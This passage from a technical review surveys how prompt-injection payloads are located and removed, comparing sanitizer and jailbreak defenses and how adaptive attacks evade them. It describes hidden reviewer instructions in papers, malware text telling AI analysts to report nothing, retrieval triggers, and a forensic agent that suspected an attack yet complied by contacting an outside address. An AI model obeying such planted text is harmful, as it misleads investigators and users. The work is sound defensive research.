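Once the investigator has the text, a plain search of the application's other documents will find exact copies. A search by meaning can find reworded copies, although it will also return harmless text. Both searches should include the agent's stored memories. Cai and colleagues describe attacks in which malicious text enters memory in one session and causes harm in another, so the log of the harmful session may record only that the agent retrieved the text. If the application keeps numerical representations of its documents for searching, CoSAI recommends rebuilding them after removing the poisoned data.

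An investigator can delete a whole review if its author is untrustworthy, but a shared report or an email thread may contain information the user needs. Jia and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could still do the user's task after PromptLocate removed the injected text. The first seven tasks in the table come from OpenPromptInjection and the last four from AgentDojo. The final column, which is not in the paper, shows how much of the performance lost to the attack returned after the removal.

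| Task | Clean data | Under attack | After removal | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Grammar correction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 76% |
| Hate speech detection | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 77% |
| Natural language inference | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 89% |
| Spam detection | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 70% |
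| Summarization | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 100% |
| Banking | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Almost nothing lost |
| Travel | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 93% |
| Slack | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 32% |
| Workspace | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 87% |

Recovery was good on most tasks but not on Slack, even though removal nearly stopped the attack there. Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker recovery to injected words that PromptLocate missed. There were apparently too few of them to make the model carry out the attacker's task, but they still interfered with the user's.

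Text left behind by an imperfect repair can also restart an attack. Jia and colleagues describe a choice between discarding every contaminated document, which leaves the user's task undone, and repairing the documents and accepting a small risk. That risk is easier to accept when summarizing a product than when running an agent that can make payments.

### Hidden instructions in papers

According to *AttnTrace*, the newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in white or tiny text in their papers to get favorable reviews from AI models. This matters to conferences such as AAAI-26, which uses a language model to write a review of each submission.

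In the test described earlier, AttnTrace traced a favorable review to such an instruction, which the PDF-to-text software had extracted with the rest of the text. An investigator could also find text hidden this way by comparing the extracted text with the visible page, which requires no language model. That comparison would miss an instruction written in visible text, and it wouldn't show whether a hidden instruction had affected the review.

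### How far to trust a stand-in model

For closed models, AttnTrace uses the attention of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The researchers tested this on outputs from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across the six models, the method found 87–92% of the passages containing planted instructions, and removing the passages it returned lowered the attack's success rate from 38–82% to 0–3%. It also found 93–100% of false documents planted in a database. After removal, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer at most one percentage point more often than they did without an attack.

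The removal results are good evidence because they measure the attacked model's response, not the stand-in's. However, the attacks in this comparison used text that both models could understand. A much stronger model might follow an encoded instruction that the stand-in can't decode, and optimized strings and shortened prompts may not carry over from one model to another.

A stand-in model is therefore best for shortlisting passages, which the investigator can then test on the attacked model. If that model no longer exists, the investigator can compare results from several stand-ins made by different developers. Agreement between them would make the result more credible, but they could all share the same weakness.

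### Incident guidance and published cases

Current guidance focuses more on collecting evidence than on analyzing the text. CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection starts with a scan of user messages, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack templates. The responder then suspends the user's session, filters the retrieved documents or disables the agent, depending on where the injection came from. These steps identify the source of the attack, but the playbook has no step for finding which words made it work.

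In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on AI agents. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the guidance lists agents' opaque decision-making as a risk because it can complicate auditing and incident response. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove how someone manipulated a system.

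Security companies have isolated and published real injections. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, identifies 22 techniques that attackers used on live websites. One site advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve the ad. Unit 42 published the text but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad checker, so it had no known successful attack to trace.

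In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima cites another published example, from the security company Check Point. A malware sample contained text telling any AI system that examined it to report finding no malware.

Companies can share such text as an indicator of compromise, a sign that others can search for in their own systems. CoSAI recommends STIX 2.1, a standard format for sharing threat information, and says that companies will often have to remove personal data first. This extra work discourages sharing. Replacing a name or an address may also stop an attack from working, so the investigator should keep the exact original under restricted access and retest any edited version before describing it as a working payload.

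Exact matching misses reworded versions of a payload, and filters built from recovered payloads have the same limitation. A short phrase matches more variants, but it will also match articles about prompt injection. Publishing a payload could also affect models that read the page. Unit 42 began its article with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the quoted commands.

None of these guides or published cases describes using Shapley values, delta debugging or another formal localization method to explain a real attack. The closest example is the Amazon system for checking contracts, where delta debugging reduced a long input to three paragraphs, but that incident was an ordinary error. Some companies may use these methods without saying so publicly.

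### Evidence that attacks the investigator's model

A language model that reads the evidence for an investigator can be attacked in the same way. Kim, Kim and Min (2026, presented at the digital forensics conference DFRWS APAC) tested a GPT-4o system that sorted messages into suspicious and normal. They wrote 300 artificial messages and made 9,000 altered versions by injecting instructions. The system gave the label the attacker wanted in 31.3% of the altered cases. A prompt telling the model to treat the evidence as untrusted data reduced this to 0.6% without lowering accuracy on clean messages.

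The attacks made normal messages look suspicious 54.1% of the time and suspicious messages look normal only 8.5% of the time, so the larger risk in this test was to innocent people. The 0.6% figure is encouraging, but an attacker who knew the defensive prompt might be able to write an attack that gets past it.

The wording of the investigator's request can also affect whether an injection works. Nakajima hid an instruction in a scheduled task on a compromised computer and asked four models to look for threats, with 50 runs for each combination of model and prompt. When the prompt set out the steps and required a fixed output format, the instruction made the models miss the threat in 0–12% of runs. With three looser prompts, the range was 0–100%. The fixed format may not be the whole reason, since the prompts differed in other ways and a false "not suspicious" verdict would still fit the format.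 *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of security logs, also found that models were much more vulnerable when summarizing than when classifying.

A model that can use tools can take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. Breitinger and colleagues placed notes on disk images and had an agent examine them with the forensic program Autopsy. One note claimed that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses, and the agent reported that there were no pictures of rhinos. Another note got the agent to save a false statement about the evidence on the examiner's computer. A third got it to contact an outside web address, which could alert a suspect. The model considered that this last request might be an attack but complied anyway. Each test was run once, on one small model, and the examiner had given the agent permission to write files and use the network.

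Localization methods differ in how exposed they are to manipulation by the text they analyze. Keep-one and occlusion run the attacked model on hostile text, but the investigator only measures its output. PromptLocate's detector uses its own vulnerability to injections to detect them. Methods that ask a model to cite its sources, explain an agent's log or judge whether an attack succeeded are more exposed, because injected text can influence the answer the investigator relies on. CoSAI recommends running AI forensic tools in an isolated environment. Isolation can prevent a hijacked tool from contacting a suspect or changing other systems, but a person still has to check the tool's conclusions against the original evidence.

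## Using localization to design defenses

A defense has to handle every input before anybody knows whether it contains an attack, so it must work faster and raise fewer false alarms than an investigator's tools need to.

### Removing the text before the model reads it

A sanitizer finds suspicious text, deletes it and passes on the rest. Methods that trace a model's answer are a poor fit for this job, because on a clean page they point to the text the user needs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, avoid the problem by tracing the answer to a different request:

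1. Give a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, the document and ask it to do whatever the document says. Have it write a single token.
2. Score each token of the document by the attention it receives from that new token.
3. Smooth the scores along the text, find the peaks, and join peaks less than ten tokens apart into groups.
4. Delete the group with the highest score if that score is above a threshold. Repeat up to five times.

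If *a*ₗ,ₕ(*k*) is the attention weight on token *k* in head *h* of layer *l*, and each layer has *H* heads, the score is

*s*(*k*) = maxₗ (1/*H*) · Σₕ *a*ₗ,ₕ(*k*)

An ordinary document contains no instructions for the model, so no group should stand out. When the researchers used the user's own question in step 1, the sanitizer deleted text that the answer depended on, and the score on clean HotpotQA documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

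The next table compares PISanitizer with other defenses on HotpotQA. Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in data, and DataFilter is a model trained to rewrite text without them. The times include writing the answer and are averages over six datasets.

| Defense | Score on clean text | Attack success, Combined Attack | Attack success, GCG | Seconds per clean input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
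| None | 0.59 | 66% | 96% | 10 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.57 | 56% | 100% | 15 |
| PromptArmor | 0.59 | 53% | 82% | 11 |
| DataFilter | 0.48 | 27% | 28% | 16 |
| PromptLocate | 0.46 | 5% | 5% | 761 |
| PISanitizer | 0.59 | 1% | 2% | 10 |

PromptLocate also stopped most attacks, but it again deleted harmless text from long documents. On a task of matching a summary to one of 30 paragraphs, it lowered accuracy without any attack from 100% to 27%. PISanitizer deleted an average of less than one token from clean documents. On attacked code, it raised the score from 0.15 to 0.37, but not to the original 0.42.

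*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a defense that learns which attention patterns indicate an injection instead of using a fixed formula. A network with under a million parameters uses the attention from the first 32 tokens of the model's response to label each input token as clean or injected. Rennervate then averages the labels over five neighboring tokens and deletes the tokens that still look injected.

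Rennervate reduced attack success from 61–86%, depending on the model, to at most 0.2% on test data like its training data. It was less reliable on new combinations of tasks, where attack success in the worst case, with Llama 3, fell only from 88% to 24%.

Stopping the attack didn't always restore the user's task either. A judge model compared answers based on sanitized text with answers based on the original clean text. If sanitizing caused no loss, the judge would choose the sanitized version about 50% of the time, but in some combinations it did so less than 10% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that the sanitizer often removed the attacker's instruction but left the data supplied with it. As in PromptLocate's Slack test, the leftover text could still spoil the answer.

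SONAR, the system in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, doesn't need attention weights. It uses a small model that estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. For the user's instruction *I* and a sentence *S*, it calculates

*alignment* = *P*(*I* supports *S*) − *P*(*I* contradicts *S*)

*pressure* = *P*(*S* contradicts *I*)

SONAR rescales both measures to show how far each sentence is from the document's average. It then flags sentences with unusually high pressure and low alignment, along with sentences that read like commands. Next, it flags neighboring sentences that fit the instruction poorly or are closely related to a flagged sentence. Deleting only the initially flagged sentences let 25% of one type of attack through, compared with 1.4% for the full method.

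SONAR always deletes at least one sentence, which lowered task performance on clean text by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Many of the test documents were very short, averaging two to ten sentences. The main rule flags a sentence whose combined score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is impossible in a document of three sentences. In such documents, SONAR relies on its command check or deletes the worst sentence. This may partly explain why changing the thresholds had no effect on the results. The researchers attribute the lack of effect to a clear separation between injected and clean text.

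Two other systems sanitize more selectively. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) describes CommandSans (Das et al., 2025) as a classifier that tags instructions aimed at AI systems and leaves instructions to human readers in place. Its developers reported no significant loss of performance on clean inputs across five benchmarks. Pai suspects that CommandSans would have more trouble with contracts and regulations, which are full of words like "shall", but has not tested this. Token Highlighter, the gradient method for jailbreaks, shrinks the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens instead of deleting the tokens. A word chosen by mistake then keeps some of its influence, but the payload can keep some too.

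### A language model as the sanitizer

PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected text, then deletes the passages that match the model's answer. It stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo tests described earlier, but did much worse when *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on documents that models use to write training questions and answers.

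The researchers put a short instruction in the middle of each document. There were 17 types, such as a rule that every answer must contain a certain phrase. On average, six models followed these instructions 87.7% of the time without a defense, 66.3% with PromptArmor, and 12.6% with a simple filter that dropped sentences and paragraphs matching suspicious keywords and patterns.

The type of injection may explain much of the difference. AgentDojo's attacks are meant to trigger actions unrelated to the user's task, whereas a rule about how to write answers could look like part of a document. Document length may matter too. On the long documents in the PISanitizer tests, 24–75% of Combined Attacks succeeded against a version of PromptArmor that used GPT-4o.

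### Narrowing the context before detection

Most systems that combine a detector with localization run the detector first, so on long documents its false alarms and missed injections affect the whole system. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, DataSentinel again flagged every clean document, while Prompt-Guard, a classifier from Meta, flagged none but missed 50–99% of the injections. When they added AttnTrace to remove influential passages after an alarm, the score on clean HotpotQA documents fell from 0.59 to 0.40 with DataSentinel, and 56% of attacks still succeeded with Prompt-Guard.

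Localizing before detecting makes detection easier. A 50-word injection is less than 0.5% of an 11,000-word document but 17% of three 100-word passages combined. This helps explain why most of DataSentinel's false alarms disappeared in the test described earlier when AttnTrace selected the passages first.

Combining AttnTrace with a detector adds a second way to miss an attack. If AttnTrace selects the right passage 95% of the time and the detector recognizes it 90% of the time, the combination catches about 86% of attacks. A payload split across more passages than the system selects would be even harder to catch. AttnTrace also runs only after a response exists, so the application has to write its answer and hold it back until the check is finished. That is practical for a summary, but too late if an agent has already sent a payment.

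### Filters and training examples

Defenders can also use a recovered payload against later attacks, either by blocking text that matches it or by adding it to a detector's training data. The main question is whether the filter or detector still works when the attacker changes the wording.

The keyword filter in the PromptArmor test shows the best case. It kept all of the clean text, while a trained classifier kept 93% and reduced compliance to 22%. But the same researchers chose the patterns and wrote the injections, so the filter may do much worse on other people's attacks. Attackers can also easily reword injections with a language model, as in the *PIArena* attacks on DataSentinel.

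Training on examples can generalize further, to new kinds of attack, but it may not carry over to new tasks. Rennervate was trained on five kinds of handwritten attack, yet it also worked against two kinds of optimized attack absent from its training data, cutting their success rates from 83–100% to 0–7% on Llama 2. It had more trouble with new tasks, as described above, and SecAlign, an earlier version of Meta-SecAlign, had a similar problem. On a set of coding tasks unlike SecAlign's training data, attacks succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 83% without the training.

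Before relying on a recovered payload, developers could measure how well a defense built from it handles rewording. They would reduce the attack to its payload, write many paraphrases, and keep those that still work on the target model. Half of the paraphrases could go into the filter or the training data and the other half into a test set. The test set should also include harmless text that quotes the payload, such as a security report. This test would not show whether the defense can stop a different kind of attack.

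### Guarantees that assume a small payload

Some defenses never locate the payload. They rely on it being small or easily damaged, and are proven to work if it is. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) sets out the conditions for two early examples from 2023.

SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that the attack is a suffix that stops working when at least *k* of its characters change. If α is the probability that one copy breaks the attack, the defense succeeds with probability

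Σₜ (*N* choose *t*) · α^*t* · (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*)

where *t* runs from *N*/2 to *N*. With ten copies, an α of 0.7 gives a success rate of 95%, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15%. Voting therefore amplifies whichever outcome is more common. On GCG suffixes, which break easily, changing 10% of the characters reduced attack success to below 1%.

Erase-and-check deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. It runs a safety filter on every version and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful. If the attack is a plain harmful request followed by a suffix of at most *d* tokens, one version is exactly the plain request. The defense therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the request alone, whatever the suffix contains. But each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm. If *d* = 20 and the filter has an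 independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, the defense would block 19% of harmless prompts.

A newer method, from *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), hides tokens instead of changing characters. It keeps a random *k* of the *N* tokens in the user's message and blocks the model's attention to the rest, leaving the system prompt and chat template visible. It repeats this many times and takes a vote on whether the model refuses. The model is trained beforehand to handle the hidden tokens. On Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

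Its guarantee assumes that the attacker changes at most *R* tokens. The probability that a copy contains none of them is

*P*₀ = (*N* − *R* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

The paper says the result is safe if the winning label's share of the vote exceeds the other label's by more than 1 − 2*P*₀, but this condition is too weak. Suppose a message has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 50, and the model refuses on 60% of the copies. If the attacker changes one token, it appears in half of the copies, so *P*₀ is 0.5 and the required lead is zero. But if every copy containing that token switched to compliance, refusals could fall to 10%. The lead must exceed 2 − 2*P*₀ to rule this out.

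With the corrected condition, the guarantee covers only very small payloads. If each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and the model refuses on 99% of the copies, the guarantee holds for up to six changed tokens, but GCG suffixes usually have 20 or more. The proof also compares prompts position by position, so inserting one word near the beginning can count as changing nearly every token after it. The measured drop to 1.2% doesn't depend on the proof, but it applies only to the attacks tested.

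### Testing the assumptions on fluent jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested whether such assumptions hold for jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-play. They collected 100 of these from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. With no defense in place, four models refused every prompt. The table gives attack success rates for the other two and for DeepSeek-R1, along with the average for all six.

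| Defense | Average | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Hide words and have the model restore them | 11% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Paraphrase and vote | 16% | 32% | 63% | 2% |
| Flag improbable text | 12% | 11% | 52% | 1% |

No defense helped much on average. This fits the theory, since changing a few characters doesn't alter what a role-play means, and a faithful paraphrase preserves the attack. Attacks that spread a request over four messages succeeded even more often, 42% of the time. A monitor that checked the conversation after each message raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the unsuccessful ones.

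The audit's claim that some defenses make models less safe is less convincing. Its main example is SmoothLLM on Phi-4, where attack success rose from 24% to 38%. It also reports a rise from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check. But erase-and-check, as the paper describes it, can only block a prompt or let it through unchanged, so it can't make an attack succeed. The rise on DeepSeek-R1 must have another cause, such as random outputs or inconsistent judging, which could also account for much of the rise on Phi-4.

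The researchers also conclude that no single region of these prompts is responsible for the attack, because erase-and-check did equally well when it removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the text was always removed from the end, so a payload near the beginning would have survived every deletion. The researchers also define their jailbreaks as having no short passage whose removal would stop them, but they didn't test this by removing other parts. In the four-component jailbreak described earlier, removing one component weakened the attack on every model. The audit is good evidence against defenses that rely on a fragile suffix, but it doesn't show that these jailbreaks lack a payload.

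### Random masking and exact removal

An attack on document search shows how much difference the right location can make. Many assistants search a collection before answering, so a planted document has no effect unless the search returns it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies documents that combine an instruction for the model with a short trigger, often ten tokens, that makes the search rank the document highly. Searches of 11 standard collections nearly always returned the instruction when it came with a trigger and never returned it otherwise.

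Masking random tokens had a negligible effect because it rarely removes much of the trigger. If a defender masks ten random tokens in a document with a ten-token trigger and 40 other tokens, two of the masked tokens will be trigger tokens on average. The chance of masking more than half of the trigger is about 1 in 500, and the chance of masking all of it is 1 in 10 billion. Removing exactly the ten trigger tokens would leave only the instruction, which the searches never returned on its own.

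Both defenders remove the same amount of text, so the advantage comes entirely from knowing where the trigger is. The trigger is hard to find because its tokens can be anywhere and often look ordinary. In one financial collection, the most common trigger token was "business". A defender could try occlusion, using the document's similarity to the user's query as the outcome function. But the words that make a legitimate document relevant would also score highly, so the defender would still need a way to distinguish them from trigger tokens.

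### When attackers adapt

The main objection to all of these defenses is that attackers can change the payload once they know how a defense finds it. They can spread it out, repeat it or disguise it. Defenders reply that these changes also make the attack weaker. Geng and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because the more strongly an instruction compels a model, the more attention it should attract in their test. They tried six adapted attacks on HotpotQA:

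| Change to the attack | Success without a defense | Success against PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 1% |
| Three copies | 82% | 4% |
| Tell the sanitizer's model to do nothing | 40% | 3% |
| Tell it to obey only under the user's request | 39% | 0% |
| Spread the instruction out with filler | 35% | 3% |
| Optimize for success and low attention | 62% | 0% |
| Optimize for low attention alone | 62% | 4% |

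Spreading the instruction out cut its success almost in half, which supports the defenders' reply. The changes meant to evade PromptLocate reduced success by a similar amount. But repetition made the attack stronger, and the optimized versions were about as effective as the original, so attackers don't always lose effectiveness when they adapt.

PISanitizer still stopped nearly all of these attacks, although the repetition test was mild. The method deletes one group of tokens per pass and makes at most five passes, so it would leave at least one of six widely separated copies. Continuing until no group exceeds the threshold would fix this but take longer.

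In the Rennervate paper's evaluation, a language model revised each attack for up to 20 attempts. Without Rennervate, these attacks succeeded 94–100% of the time. With it, they succeeded 0–1% of the time on four models but 19% of the time on Llama 3.

SONAR let through at most 1% of attacks that mixed fragments of a command with sentences resembling the user's request. That result is hard to interpret without knowing whether these attacks would have worked on an undefended model. Performance on the user's task also fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.67–0.69, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service.

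Disguise may be the hardest change to counter. Pai had a model write injections in the style of the surrounding text and put them into 122 real documents, including company filings and medical abstracts. The injections succeeded 25.4% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5. Paraphrasing the documents, which had reduced the success of similar attacks by 55–84% on artificial documents, lowered this only to 24.6%. PARSE, which rewrites suspicious sentences and checks that the facts are unchanged, lowered it to 15.6%. PARSE allowed only four fewer successes than marking where the outside text begins and ends, and its improvement over no defense wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The modest 25.4% could mean that disguise weakens an attack, or that the model resists injections well in general.

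Most of these tests come from the defenses' own developers, who may not search for weaknesses as hard as an attacker would. In the study of document search, the researchers developed the attack themselves, and two defenses failed against it. Paraphrasing the user's query initially reduced retrieval of the planted text by less than 10 percentage points in most collections. After the researchers optimized the trigger for several paraphrases at once, retrieval returned to its original level or rose above it. A filter for improbable text failed because repeating the planted text made it look more natural than the genuine documents.
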